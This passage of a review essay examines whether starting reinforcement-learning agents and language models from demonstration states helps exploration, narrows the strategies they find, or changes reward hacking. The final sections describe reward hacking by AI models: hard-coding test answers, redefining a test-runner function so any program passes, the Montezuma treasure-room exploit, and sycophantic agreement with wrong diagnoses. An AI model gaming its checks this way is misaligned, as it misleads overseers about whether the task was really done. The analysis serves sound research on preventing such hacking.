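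Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. The policy has one adjustable number for each situation and a shared number that expresses a general preference for one action over the other. Improving in either situation pushes the shared number in the wrong direction for the other. Let p be the probability of success in the harder situation and q the probability in the easier one. Under the standard policy-gradient update, p changes at the rate

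h(2h − e), where h = p(1 − p) and e = q(1 − q)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, p changes at a rate of −0.006, so the learner gets worse in the harder situation, while q rises at a rate of about 0.10. p recovers only when the learner has nearly mastered the easier situation and e has become small. If p has fallen to 0.02 by then, it will improve about 21 times more slowly than at 0.1, which produces a long plateau in the learning curve. When Schaul and colleagues increased the number of situations to eight, the learner typically mastered the last few one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the one before.

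A better starting point can prevent this pattern. If a head start raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 while q is still 0.5, the rate becomes +0.036 and the learner improves in both situations together. In this example, that happens only if p is above about 0.15.

Qu and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. They trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 problems that it could already solve about 30 per cent of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but soon stalled at a lower level than it reached when trained on the hard problems alone. When the added problems were easier, with the model already solving them about 60 per cent of the time, it learned to solve even fewer of the hard ones.

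In a smaller version of the experiment, the model trained on one hard problem and one easy one. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard problem. A related easy problem slowed it less, although the model had been equally good at both easy problems before training. The conflict therefore didn't depend only on how easy the added problem was. The model learned the hard problem fastest when it also practised that problem with a prefix from a human solution. One pair of problems can't show how common such conflicts are, but the results from larger mixtures suggest that this pair was not unusual.

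Rewarding the model for at least one success in a group of attempts, instead of for its average result, did not solve the problem. The model still needs an occasional success to learn from, and this reward also narrows the difference between correct and incorrect attempts. Qu and colleagues found that a model trained this way solved fewer hard problems than one given ordinary training.

Human start states therefore bias training towards what the demonstrator did, while ordinary starts bias it towards what the learner can already do. When the learner can't do anything useful yet, the demonstrator's bias is usually the smaller problem. However, ray interference doesn't always appear. Schaul and colleagues note that many complex systems show no plateaus, perhaps because skills often help each other or because common training techniques reduce conflict between them.

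### The stronger pull of imitation

Imitation uses the demonstrator's actions as well as states, so it carries over more of the demonstrator's habits. In the maze with the shortcut, Resnick and colleagues expect a behaviour-cloning agent to do worse than backplay, because it would follow the recording into the basin every time. They also expect it to struggle in squares just off the recorded route, where it has no examples to copy. A backplay agent explores those squares as it trains.

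In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues measured the effect of varying the amount of demonstration data. They built eight tasks in simulated rooms whose layout changed every time, and collected 100 human demonstrations of each. Their agent, R2D3, uses no resets. It learns from a mixture of its own experience and the recorded steps, including the human actions, but is trained to maximise reward rather than to match the demonstrator. R2D3 learned six of the tasks, while behaviour cloning learned none and the same agent without demonstrations never earned a positive reward.

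The demonstrations influenced where R2D3 explored long before it could solve a task. In one task, it had to push a block of the right colour onto a sensor. After five billion steps it was still far from succeeding, but it spent most of its time in the relevant part of the room and often moved the blocks. The agent without demonstrations wandered at random. Demonstrations can therefore bias exploration towards places humans visited, even when no attempt begins there.

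Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 agents with different shares of demonstration data. Smaller shares consistently worked better, and the best share was very small but not zero. The researchers suspect that larger shares make the agent fit the demonstrations too closely to cope with new layouts. A demonstration reset avoids part of this risk because the learner never trains on the human actions. The demonstration also stops affecting the starting points once all attempts begin at the ordinary start.

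One advantage of imitation is that it can avoid ray interference, which disappears in the two-situation example of Schaul and colleagues when training supplies the correct action. The two situations still push the shared number in opposite directions, but the learner can improve without succeeding first, so it doesn't neglect the harder situation.

### Reducing the biases

Mixing ordinary starts with demonstration starts moves μ closer to the real task, but a small share of ordinary starts may not be enough. In the cave and forest example, an even mix would put half of all attempts in the cave, and training would still produce the wrong specialist. About 71 per cent of attempts would have to use the game's own starts before training produced the cave specialist. Real learners seldom face such a sharp choice, and the even mix in Qu and colleagues' method worked well. Ecoffet and colleagues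 used far fewer ordinary starts on Atari, adding the game's true beginning as an eleventh "demonstration" alongside ten real ones. If the program chose evenly among them, about 9 per cent of attempts began there.

A mixture of start states can also bring back ray interference, because starts near the goal are easier than starts far from it. Schaul and colleagues warn that choosing tasks by recent learning progress makes the problem worse, since tasks that are already improving get even more practice. A schedule that adapts to the learner should therefore keep a minimum share of attempts for the difficult starts. Xi and colleagues' R3 does this by mixing all its cutting points throughout training.

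Several demonstrations help to the extent that they differ. Ten recordings of the long way round the maze would still leave the shortcut unexplored. *Go-Explore* took its ten routes from ten separate searches, which makes shared habits less likely than in ten recordings by one player. To give the learner practice in recovering from mistakes, designers can keep the errors in a recording, start some attempts from the learner's own failures, or add noise during training.

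Training can also continue from the true start after the curriculum ends, as it did in Resnick and colleagues' mazes. This removes the mismatch between the training starts and the task's own starts, and gives the learner time to adjust. But a policy that has become nearly deterministic may no longer try the first step of a shortcut, however many attempts it gets. The final phase therefore needs enough randomness for the learner to leave the demonstrator's route, but a long task limits how much randomness can be used, as Salimans and Chen found when tuning their agent.

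An average over all starting points can hide these problems. To detect ray interference, Schaul and colleagues recommend tracking each part of the task separately and checking whether some parts stall while others improve. For a learner trained with resets, that means measuring success separately from the true start and from each stage of the recording. Testing the learner from states just after a mistake would also show whether it can recover.

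## Does it narrow what a policy discovers?

Starting from a demonstrator's states may limit a learner to the demonstrator's solutions. This concern can mean that the final policy cannot depart from the demonstration, that it learns fewer ways to solve the task than a policy that explored from scratch, or that it is as narrow as a policy trained by imitation. One concern can be justified without the others. For example, an agent that finds a shortcut and always takes it has left the demonstrator's route but has still learned only one way to reach the goal.

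### How to measure breadth

Researchers can easily measure how far a policy departs from the human recording by comparing its route, moves or score with the recording's. To measure how varied the policy's solutions are, they need many attempts from the same starting point, because different starting points require different solutions anyway.

The most direct measure is a count of distinct strategies. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) sorts a language model's solutions into clusters and merges the clusters that have the same solution structure. Park and colleagues use the *Vendi score* for robot movements, which estimates the effective number of different trajectories in a set. For m trajectories, they give every pair a similarity between 0 and 1 and put the results in a table K with m rows and m columns. The score is

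exp(−Σ λ log λ)

where the λ are the eigenvalues of K divided by m. Twenty identical trajectories score 1, and twenty with nothing in common score 20. If ten follow one path and ten follow a completely different one, the score is 2. If 19 follow the first path and one follows the second, it is only about 1.2, so a rare alternative counts for little.

For language models, researchers often measure variety with pass@k at a large k. Suppose one model always solves three of ten problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each of the ten 30 per cent of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 30 per cent, but at k = 16 the first still scores 30 per cent and the second scores 99.7 per cent. Yet the second model may use a single method on every problem and often make mistakes. Pass@k is therefore only indirect evidence of variety, as *SPS* (2026) acknowledges. That paper also measures how similar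 the solutions are to each other.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the policy's next choice is. It is zero when the policy always makes the same choice and highest when all choices are equally likely. Low entropy means there is little variety left to explore, but high entropy may just be noise. When Qu and colleagues rewarded a model for high entropy, its entropy rose out of control and it did not solve more of the hard problems. Variety in wording can also differ from variety in method. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a training method made the reasoning in correct solutions more varied but slightly reduced the variety of their word pairs.

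### Leaving the demonstrated route

The policy can depart from the demonstration. In Pommerman, the agent that Resnick and colleagues trained with backplay learned to throw bombs, which neither the program that supplied its recordings nor any earlier competitor had done. But one new tactic doesn't show how many ways of winning the agent had learned.

Robots can also learn a different solution from the one their start states seem to suggest. Yin and colleagues started about a quarter of their attempts with the object already in the gripper. In the drawer task, the trained policy still flipped the drawer over repeatedly and then pushed it into the cabinet, without picking it up. In the table-leg task, it picked up the leg but pressed it against the table to get a better grip before screwing it in. A program had generated these start states, so unlike states from a human recording, they didn't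 form a route for the policy to follow.

Setlur and colleagues looked most closely at a change of strategy. They trained a model on each of two hard mathematics problems, using only prefixes cut from one correct solution, and searched the model's answers for a keyword that indicated the strategy. In one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result in graph theory. At first, about 90 per cent of the model's answers to the prefixed problem mentioned it too. That share fell steadily during training, while mentions of Dirichlet's theorem rose from under 2 per cent. The same change appeared when the model attempted the problem without a prefix, although it never trained on that version.

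The model had evidently learned to reject an approach that its prefixes contained. But the experiment covered only two problems, and a model can name a theorem without relying on it. Replacing one theorem with another also doesn't make the model broader, even though it is a departure. The solutions came from the model itself before training, so it dropped its own approach, not a person's.

Qu and colleagues give one detailed example of training with human prefixes. After training, their model solved a problem without help by considering the largest element of a set and looking at extreme cases, as the human solution had, but it didn't use the human solution's geometric sequence. The resemblance disappeared when they told the model not to revisit the human text, so the overlap that transfers skill to the beginning of a problem seems to transfer some of the human approach too.

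### Why one solution tends to win

A simple model of training explains why a policy may drop a demonstrated strategy and still end up with only one. Suppose the policy chooses among whole strategies and has an adjustable preference for each. Let p be the share of attempts that use a strategy, s its success rate, and J the average success rate over all attempts. Under the standard policy-gradient update, the preference changes at the rate

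p(s − J)

A policy might have two strategies that each succeed 90 per cent of the time. It uses the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent, and everything else it tries fails. Its overall success rate, J, is then about 0.28. Its preference for the first strategy grows 30 times as fast as its preference for the second, so the first takes over only because the policy used it more at the start.

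Now suppose the policy uses a poor strategy in 90 per cent of attempts, with a 10 per cent success rate, and a good one in 2 per cent of attempts, with an 80 per cent success rate. The remaining attempts fail, so J is 0.106. The preference for the common strategy falls slightly, and the preference for the rare one rises. Something like this may have happened with the two theorems.

In this model, a policy tends to settle on one strategy even when it explores from scratch. A demonstration doesn't cause this tendency, but it can decide which strategy gets a head start. A better strategy can overtake the demonstrated one only if the policy tries it often enough to collect some successes. The policy is unlikely to keep using two equally good strategies unless the designer rewards variety.

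### Narrow solutions in robotics

The robot experiments of Park and colleagues fit this account. To compare how methods solved the same task, the researchers traced the gripper's path in 24 successful attempts by each method, all from one fixed layout of the objects. The reverse curriculum, which started from 20 human demonstrations, kept to a narrow set of paths, even though its training ended on ordinary random layouts.

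Yet the reverse curriculum often found a direct path that was much quicker than the human one. In simulation, a camera policy trained on its data put a banana in a bowl in 8.4 seconds when it succeeded. A policy trained on human movements fitted to new layouts took 21.5 seconds, and sometimes made an unnecessary detour around the banana before picking it up. Methods that adapt or perturb human movements mostly produced variations on what the person had done. The reverse curriculum departed further from the demonstrations, but it found only a narrow range of solutions.

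This is the clearest evidence of narrowing, but it doesn't show that the human start states caused it, because there was no comparison policy trained only from ordinary layouts. The recorded actions in the training data may also have contributed, and a scripted motion planner that used no demonstrations was narrow too. The paper's explanation, that a policy with one reliable solution gains nothing by looking for another, would apply to any learner with a sparse reward.

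They made the policy broader without changing the demonstrations or the curriculum. At the start of each attempt, their program draws three random numbers, which the policy can see. The policy earns a bonus for moving through the task in a direction that matches those numbers, so different numbers should lead to different solutions. Only successful attempts earn the bonus. Without that condition, the bonus outweighed the reward for finishing and the policy never learned the task.

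With the bonus, the policy found distinct successful paths on all four tasks and had the highest average Vendi score of the methods compared, although varied copies of human movements scored higher on one task, stacking cubes. Larger bonuses kept increasing variety, but the camera-based policies trained on the data did best with a moderate bonus because too much variety made success less reliable. Starting from human states can therefore still lead to a broad set of solutions, at least when the reward favours variety.

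Yin and colleagues studied a different kind of breadth, the range of situations a policy can handle. On the easy version of the table-leg task, the policy trained with a curriculum of recorded states succeeded from a much smaller part of the starting area than their own policy did. They also disturbed start states from the demonstrations with forces of different sizes. The policies trained with demonstrations quickly became less successful under small disturbances, while large ones hardly affected their own policy.

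The variety of start states mattered even without demonstrations. When Yin and colleagues generated a narrower range of grips on the table leg, the policy learned more slowly and succeeded less often. This suggests that recordings of someone who always holds an object the same way would be a poor source of start states, even if there were many of them.

More recordings of one approach may only make the policy more likely to use that approach. Dai and colleagues' block-stacking arm copied the order in which the demonstrator worked only when it had the larger set of recordings, though its imitation stage may have caused this.

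### Is exploring from scratch any broader?

Many of the experiments that made demonstration resets famous can't show whether the resets narrow what a policy discovers. Resnick and colleagues' agents, for example, learned nothing useful from the ordinary start in the mazes or in Pommerman, so there is no successful policy to compare for breadth. The demonstrations may well have steered the learner towards one of several possible solutions, but agents trained from the ordinary start didn't find any.

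Exploring from scratch is often narrow, even when it works. According to *Back to Basics*, ordinary reinforcement learning keeps reinforcing the answers a language model is already most confident in, and entropy collapses. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this loss of variety as a general effect of this kind of training. Early gains in accuracy use up entropy, and accuracy stops improving once the entropy is gone.

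*The Model Knows Another Way* examines problems on which a model's first group of attempts all failed. Switching to the best alternative strategy solved far more of these problems than making more attempts with the model's usual strategy or leaving the strategy open. A demonstration that uses a strategy the model rarely tries could therefore broaden its exploration.

Chess programs have a similar weakness. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) argues that the self-taught AlphaZero settles on one near-optimal way of playing and plays badly in some unfamiliar positions. Human players can solve most of the puzzles that confuse strong programs. The researchers trained a team of players within one network and rewarded all but one of them for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The team solved more puzzles than AlphaZero. Choosing the right player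 for each opening also made the team 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, which corresponds to scoring about 57 per cent against it.

KataGo's training on the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem showed that human positions can add to what a self-taught Go program learns. Neither project compared how many strategies a program finds when seeded with human positions and when purely self-taught, so they don't show which has the broader range, but they do show that exploring from scratch also has blind spots.

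Language models allow a more direct comparison, because they make some progress in training both with and without prefixes. Setlur and colleagues found that their prefix-trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. On AIME 2025, it led by 18 percentage points with eight attempts and by 28 points, or about eight of the competition's 30 problems, with 64. On the training problems, the share that the model could solve within 32 attempts kept rising, while the other methods levelled off. Training with prefixes spread improvement more evenly across problems than ordinary training, which mostly improved performance on the few problems that the model happened to solve early.

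The prefixes in this comparison came from the model itself. Qu and colleagues took theirs from human solutions, and their results are less consistent. The table shows how many percentage points the prefixes added over the same training without them. The first figure in each cell is for one attempt and the second is for 16.

| Training problems | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
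| Hard only | +2.0 / +9.6 | +3.5 / +1.2 | +6.8 / +3.7 |
| Hard and 256 easy | +6.1 / +15.1 | +1.6 / +1.4 | +0.9 / +4.3 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | +11.7 / +11.3 | +0.1 / +0.5 | +3.4 / +10.3 |

The model trained with human prefixes never fell behind the one trained without them when both had 16 attempts at a problem. It should have done so if the prefixes had confined it to a few lines of reasoning. In five of the nine comparisons, its lead was larger with 16 attempts than with a single attempt. Where the lead shrank, that is only weak evidence of narrowing, especially on AIME, where the models trained without prefixes already solved more than 81 per cent of the problems within 16 attempts.

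Other kinds of help give similar results. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gives hints only for steps where a model gets stuck, and gradually withdraws them. Its model outperformed an ordinarily trained one at every number of attempts tested, though by less as the number grew. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) used pass@k to check whether hints had trapped its model in one type of solution. The model led an ordinarily trained one by 3.3 points with one attempt and was still ahead with 16. In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025), entropy stayed higher with hints than without them throughout training.

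So there is little sign that prefixes or hints make language models narrower than ordinary training does. However, the evidence is mostly pass@k and entropy, and neither measures how many different methods a model uses, so a model could solve more problems while using the same human method on each.

### Imitation narrows more

The comparison with imitation is clearer. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same correct solutions that supplied their prefixes, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its entropy dropped sharply during fine-tuning and later fell as low as 0.01, equivalent to choosing the same one of two tokens about 999 times in 1,000. The fine-tuned model got better at solving problems in one attempt, but its success rate with 64 attempts began to fall after about 100 updates. The model trained with prefixes kept most of its entropy.

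Imitating human solutions did even more damage in Qu and colleagues' experiments. On HMMT 2025, the untrained model solved 53 per cent of problems within 16 attempts. Training with human prefixes raised this to 67 per cent, while imitating the full solutions lowered it to 48 per cent. Imitation also made single attempts less accurate, so the loss isn't purely one of variety.

*E3-TIR* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, counts clusters of distinct solutions. Late in training, a model that began with imitation produced far fewer clusters than one that used reinforcement learning from the beginning.

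*Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) attributes the effect to the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Making the expert's answer more likely therefore makes the other answers less likely overall, so exploration stays close to what the expert did. A masked prefix avoids this because the update never raises the probability of the expert's text. The learner may still come to favour the expert's approach, but only if that approach earns rewards.

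Some methods that use prefixes also train on them, which may bring back part of the problem. In *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, methods that used stronger supervision on prefixes or direct fine-tuning gave less consistent gains as the number of attempts increased.

### When to expect narrowing

The risk of narrowing is greatest when the learner has only one demonstration. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that entropy falls more slowly when the learner discovers several different correct solutions. Several demonstrations help for the same reason, provided they show different approaches.

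It also matters where the approaches diverge. A learner that starts halfway through a recorded proof can still find an alternative that differs only in the last few lines, but if the two differ in the first line, the choice was made before the learner started. In most of Setlur and colleagues' training problems, at least the first 40 per cent of a solution was already written, so any strategy chosen there was in place before the model began. Their models could still change course, because a language model can abandon an approach it has already written down. An agent that has taken the long way round a maze has to walk back, which takes extra steps.

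Narrowing is most likely if training stops before the learner has practised from the true start, since it may never have faced the early choice. But practising from the true start doesn't guarantee breadth. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the learner trained with a reverse curriculum ended its training on ordinary layouts and still remained narrow, presumably because it already had a solution that worked.

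Designers can counter this by making the learner try something else when it restarts. Trudeau and Bowling have their program choose the first few moves of every game partly at random, including games that begin from an archived position. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) restarts half of its training games from stored positions where the program's search had found several plausible moves, and requires the program to play one it hasn't tried there before. Once the program has tried them all, it removes the position from the archive. The same rule could work with human recordings. The learner would start in the state the person reached but have to choose a different next move.

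## Does it make reward hacking more or less likely than exploring from scratch?

No published experiment seems to have compared how often learners hack their reward when trained from demonstration states rather than from the ordinary start. The indirect evidence comes from exploits that game-playing agents happened to find, training runs that varied the problems but not the starting points, and reasoning about which behaviour a training update strengthens. This evidence is mixed. A good start state can help a learner find an intended solution before it finds a hack, but restarting can also make a hack easier to repeat.

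### What counts as a hack

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts any high-scoring action that developers or users did not intend as specification gaming. For learners that explore, the definition should also require that the designer would reject the behaviour. Otherwise it would cover every surprising shortcut, including those designers are glad to have.

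In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on coding problems with known flaws in the reward. One problem asks how many ways there are to colour a grid of a given size. The prompt included a few worked examples, and a program could earn the full reward just by getting those right. One generated program simply copied the example answers, returning 3 for a 1-by-1 grid, 6 for a 1-by-2 grid, 580,986 for a 5-by-5 grid, and 0 for every other size.

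Montezuma's Revenge contains an exploit that players call the treasure room curse. Each level ends in a room full of gems, and after a while the game moves the player on to the next level. A particular sequence of actions prevents this, so the player can stay in the room forever, collecting new gems worth 1,000 points each.

### Doing without hand-made rewards

Resets might reduce hacking because they make a sparse reward usable, so the designer doesn't need to reward partial progress. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a household robot that is rewarded for getting closer to a coffee machine and may knock over furniture or drive through a wall on the way. If some attempts started near the machine, rewarding only arrival could be enough. Resnick and colleagues make a similar case for backplay.

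Resets make it easier to train a model without hand-made rewards. Leaving these rewards out reduces the opportunities for hacking because, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, each reward added to guide a model gives it something new to exploit. Resets don't make such rewards safe to use, however. Xi and colleagues' model was already training from partial solutions when a larger reward for writing any number made it less accurate, which may have been reward hacking.

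A sparse reward can still reward the wrong behavior. The robot that drives through a wall to reach the coffee machine still gets the full reward for arriving. Coding tasks usually have a sparse reward already, since most of it depends on passing the tests. If the tests are flawed, replacing a dense reward with a sparse one doesn't help.

### One hack among sixteen attempts

Resets may also reduce hacking by making real solutions more common. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a hack's effect on training depends on the other attempts in its group. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, each success earns 1 and each failure 0, and the tests can't tell a hack from a real solution.

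| Attempts in the group | Average reward | Advantage of each success | Hack's share of the positive reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hack, 15 failures | 1/16 | 15/16 | All of it |
| 1 hack, 5 honest successes, 10 failures | 6/16 | 5/8 | One sixth |
| 1 hack, 13 honest successes, 2 failures | 14/16 | 1/8 | One fourteenth |

When no honest attempt in a group succeeds, as is usual on a hard problem, the hack gets all the positive reinforcement. In a group of 16 attempts with one hack, if the model solves the problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts, the other 15 will all fail 98.5 per cent of the time. If a prefix raises the honest success rate to 30 per cent, they will all fail in only about one group in 200.

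Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which makes rare successes count for more. When the hack is the only success in the group, its advantage is then about 3.9. If the group also has five honest successes, the hack's advantage drops to 1.3.

Training still strengthens the preference for hacking in both cases. In the group with five honest successes, each hack earned a reward of 1, while honest attempts averaged 5/15, or one third. In the simple model of training in which the preference for a strategy changes at the rate p(s − J), the preference for hacking grows at 0.059 when no honest attempt succeeds and at 0.039 when five do. Growth is a third slower with five successes, but it stops only when honest attempts succeed as often as hacks. A prefix therefore gives the model more time to get good at the real task, and whether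 that is enough depends on how fast it learns.

The answer also depends on whether the hack earns more reward than honest play. In the coding problems of Deng and colleagues, a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, so a model that can reliably solve the problems has nothing to gain by hacking. The treasure room exploit earns more reward than honest play, so a learner that discovers both will tend to move to the exploit, even if it learned to play honestly first.

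A model can learn to hack even when hacking earns less reward than solving the task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model to answer medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5. The model learned to agree anyway, presumably because agreeing is easier than diagnosing. Demonstration states should help most in cases like this, because the honest answer earns more reward once the model can find it.

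*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in simple grid worlds built for safety research. It attributes the hacking to a failure of exploration, in which a capable model settles on a locally rewarding strategy before discovering the safe one. Starting some attempts partway along the safe route should help. According to the paper, however, standard improvements to exploration probably won't be enough by themselves, because the model is still maximising a reward that only approximates what the designer wants.

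### How a restart can spread a hack

Starting near a reward makes it easier to learn how to get it, whether by doing the task as intended or by using an exploit. An exploit that takes 20 exact steps is as hard to find from the ordinary start as the end of the 20-state cliff walk, but it is easy to find from one step before the end. Similarly, a coding agent might restart from a saved attempt in which it has just opened the file containing the tests. It could then change the tests immediately, whereas an agent that starts from the bug report would first have to find them.

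Reward hacking can also advance a curriculum. Salimans and Chen's algorithm moves the starting point back once one attempt in five matches the demonstrator's score, even if those attempts used an exploit and the agent learned nothing about the intended task. The intended route is then longer, while the exploit may be just as easy as before.

Methods that adjust prefixes to keep the success rate near 50 per cent also keep reinforcing hacks. A hack's advantage (its reward minus the average reward) shrinks towards zero as a model approaches perfect honest performance, but it stays at about one half if half of the attempts keep failing. Any hacks count towards the 50 per cent, which can lead the program to shorten the prefixes too soon.

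A demonstration may contain a hack. A player who knows a glitch may use it, and a program that collects demonstrations automatically can select for hacks without anyone noticing. Setlur and colleagues, for example, sample from a model until it produces a correct solution. If a model solves a coding problem legitimately once in 2,000 attempts and passes the tests with a hack once in 500, then four out of five passing solutions are hacks. This is worst when legitimate solutions are rare, which is also when prefixes are most useful. A person writing a solution would seldom include a hack by accident, which is an argument for starting from human-reached states.

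In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) study hacks in training examples. Deng and colleagues cite it, among other work, when they say that reinforcement learning can discover a rare hack and rapidly amplify it. Imitating an example that contains a hack is worse than starting from it, because imitation trains the model to write the hack itself. Starting from a masked prefix doesn't train the model to write the hack in that prefix, but the model may still learn to finish the hack if that is the easiest way to earn the reward.

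Finally, the protection may end when the prefix is removed. Suppose a model gets five honest successes in 16 attempts with a prefix and none without it. Without the prefix, any hack again receives all the positive reinforcement. The outcome depends on whether practice with prefixes has improved the model's performance on the problem without one. It did in the mathematics experiments of Setlur and colleagues and of Qu and colleagues, but neither group tested problems with a known exploit.

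### The treasure room in the archive

*Go-Explore* provides the best record of what a search with restarts does when the game contains an exploit. When the cells were shrunken screens, 57 of 100 searches finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route used an exploit called the treasure room curse.

The archive's rules encouraged this. The archive keeps the higher-scoring of two routes to a cell, so every extra gem produced a "better" route to the same place, and the search could restart from there and collect another. Each replacement also reset some of the counts that normally make the search less likely to return to a cell it has already used. A search that restarts from its best results will keep and extend an exploit as readily as a legitimate discovery.

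The designers removed the exploit before training a policy by discarding every route that had not reached the highest level in its archive. This worked because a player who triggers the curse can't leave the room, so any route that reached a new level had not used the curse on the previous one. The fix was simple, but it relied on people noticing the exploit and knowing how it worked.

The five policies trained from the remaining routes finished the first level in 99.8 per cent of tests, so they can't have been staying in the treasure room, even though doing so was still rewarded. This is weak evidence that clean start states can keep a policy away from an exploit, since there was no comparison with policies trained from the routes that used the curse. The sequence that triggers the curse may also be hard to find by chance, in which case the policies would have avoided it whatever their start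 states.

The way a search chooses its restarts may matter too. In the version with game knowledge, each level below the highest one reached cut a cell's selection weight by a factor of ten, so a treasure room two levels back had a hundredth of the usual weight. None of the highest-scoring routes in this version used the curse. *Go-Explore* attributes this to the preference for higher levels, since going back for more gems no longer competed well with finding new rooms. But the two versions also defined their cells differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restart rule.

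These searches can't be compared fairly with exploring from scratch, because most earlier agents never reached the treasure room and so had no chance to use the exploit. Among the methods that *Go-Explore* reviews, the best one without demonstrations finished the first level in only 10 per cent of its runs. Any method that makes agents more capable will probably give them more chances to hack, so a fair test has to compare agents that play about equally well.

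### An unexpected key

Salimans and Chen's agent is a less clear case of reward hacking. A little over four minutes into the game, it took a different route from the demonstration, using a key that the researchers didn't know would reappear.

If the aim is to play Montezuma's Revenge well, the agent's use of the key is a discovery rather than a hack. It meets part of the definition of a hack, since nobody training the agent intended the key to be used this way and the agent scored well. But the agent used the key to continue through the game, while the treasure room curse stops the game from continuing. Salimans and Chen also describe the key as a feature of the game and report the discovery without objection.

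Other cases are harder to judge. The version of Go-Explore that returns to cells by its own actions learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. In Montezuma's Revenge, which has no penalty for losing a life, Ecoffet and colleagues found that the agent often reached the treasure room with no lives to spare, where an emulator bug stopped it from moving on to the next level. They therefore ended each attempt at the first death. In Pitfall, an agent that enters a room from the right can skip the obstacles by dying, because the game then puts it on the left. Ecoffet and colleagues knew about this trick and allowed it.

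The score can't distinguish these cases, because the key, the lost lives and the gems all help to raise it. Forcing the agent to stay close to the demonstration would rule out most hacks, but also discoveries like the key. A designer who wants the agent to improve on the demonstrator still has to look at what the agent does.

### What happens when the problems get easier

Language models also learn to hack from ordinary starts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained versions exploited flaws in their tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often. The average increase was 43 per cent on non-coding tasks and 301 per cent on coding tasks. Some of the increase reflects ability, since the earlier versions struggled to get far enough in the more complicated tasks to hack them.

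Two sets of coding experiments varied how often a model could succeed honestly. They didn't change the start states, but they bear on the idea that honest successes compete with hacks. Both used programming problems whose prompt mentions but doesn't show a function that will run the tests. If the model writes its own version of that function, the reward check runs that version, so the model can make any program pass.

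Wong and colleagues replaced some of the hard problems in their training set with easier ones. Before training, the model could solve 20 per cent of the original set and 49 per cent of the easiest set. It learned to hack in all ten runs on the original set but in only six of ten on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. With ten runs on each set, the difference in how often it learned to hack could be partly luck, but the delay is well supported. Training for twice as long on the easiest set barely changed the results, so the easier problems apparently did more than delay the hacking.

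Deng and colleagues trained models on the same problems in different orders. Their dataset covers 325 training runs and more than 19 million attempts. They define hacking as having taken over at the first step where at least half of the attempts are hacks. This happened earlier when the easy problems came first than with many of the other orders. They tentatively suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end of training, when honest successes are too rare to compete with a hack the model has already found.

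If that explanation is right, the two results agree. Wong and colleagues included easier problems throughout training, so honest successes never ran out, whereas an easy-first order uses up the easy problems early. A reverse curriculum resembles the easy-first order because it starts with short, easy endings and finishes with whole problems. But unlike in an easy-first order, the model has already practised the endings of the hard problems by the time it reaches them, which may keep honest successes common enough when the prefix disappears.

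A steady mixture of problems with and without prefixes, like the one Qu and colleagues use, is closer to what Wong and colleagues did. It doesn't directly prevent hacking on the unprefixed problems, because GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same unprefixed problem. If one of those attempts is a hack and the rest fail, the hack still gets all the positive reinforcement in its group. The prefixed problems can help only by making the model better at honest solutions in general. Adding easier problems reduced hacking overall, which suggests that added problems can help in this way.

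Deng and colleagues built a simulator that estimates how much hacking on one problem increases hacking on others. The highest-ranked problems produced shortcuts, such as hard-coded answers, that were much rarer than ordinary wrong programs but came to dominate training. A few start states close to an exploit could therefore increase hacking even in attempts that begin elsewhere.

The experiments also suggest that more efficient exploration can lead to hacking sooner. Hacking took over earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, probably because a larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a rare hack. Resets put a learner in more varied situations, which may have a similar effect if some of those situations are near an exploit.

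The order of the problems made a large difference. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training runs, hacking became dominant 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders, so the model could train for almost twice as long before this happened. The share of honest solutions just before that point was also slightly higher. A schedule for shortening prefixes could probably be tuned in the same way, but a designer would first need to know which schedules are risky.

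### When the reward is a learned model

Tasks such as writing summaries have no tests to tamper with, but a language model can still hack them by exploiting errors in the reward model. In this problem, called *over-optimisation*, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the text, as people would judge it, stops improving or falls. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* explains that an ordinary reward model gives a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so the language model can learn to produce texts that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

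Resetting to a point inside an existing text might limit reward hacking. In Chang and colleagues' method, the language model continues a partly written summary, so the opening is similar to the texts on which the reward model trained, and only the ending can drift away from them. But the language model must eventually write whole summaries, and nothing stops it from drifting then.

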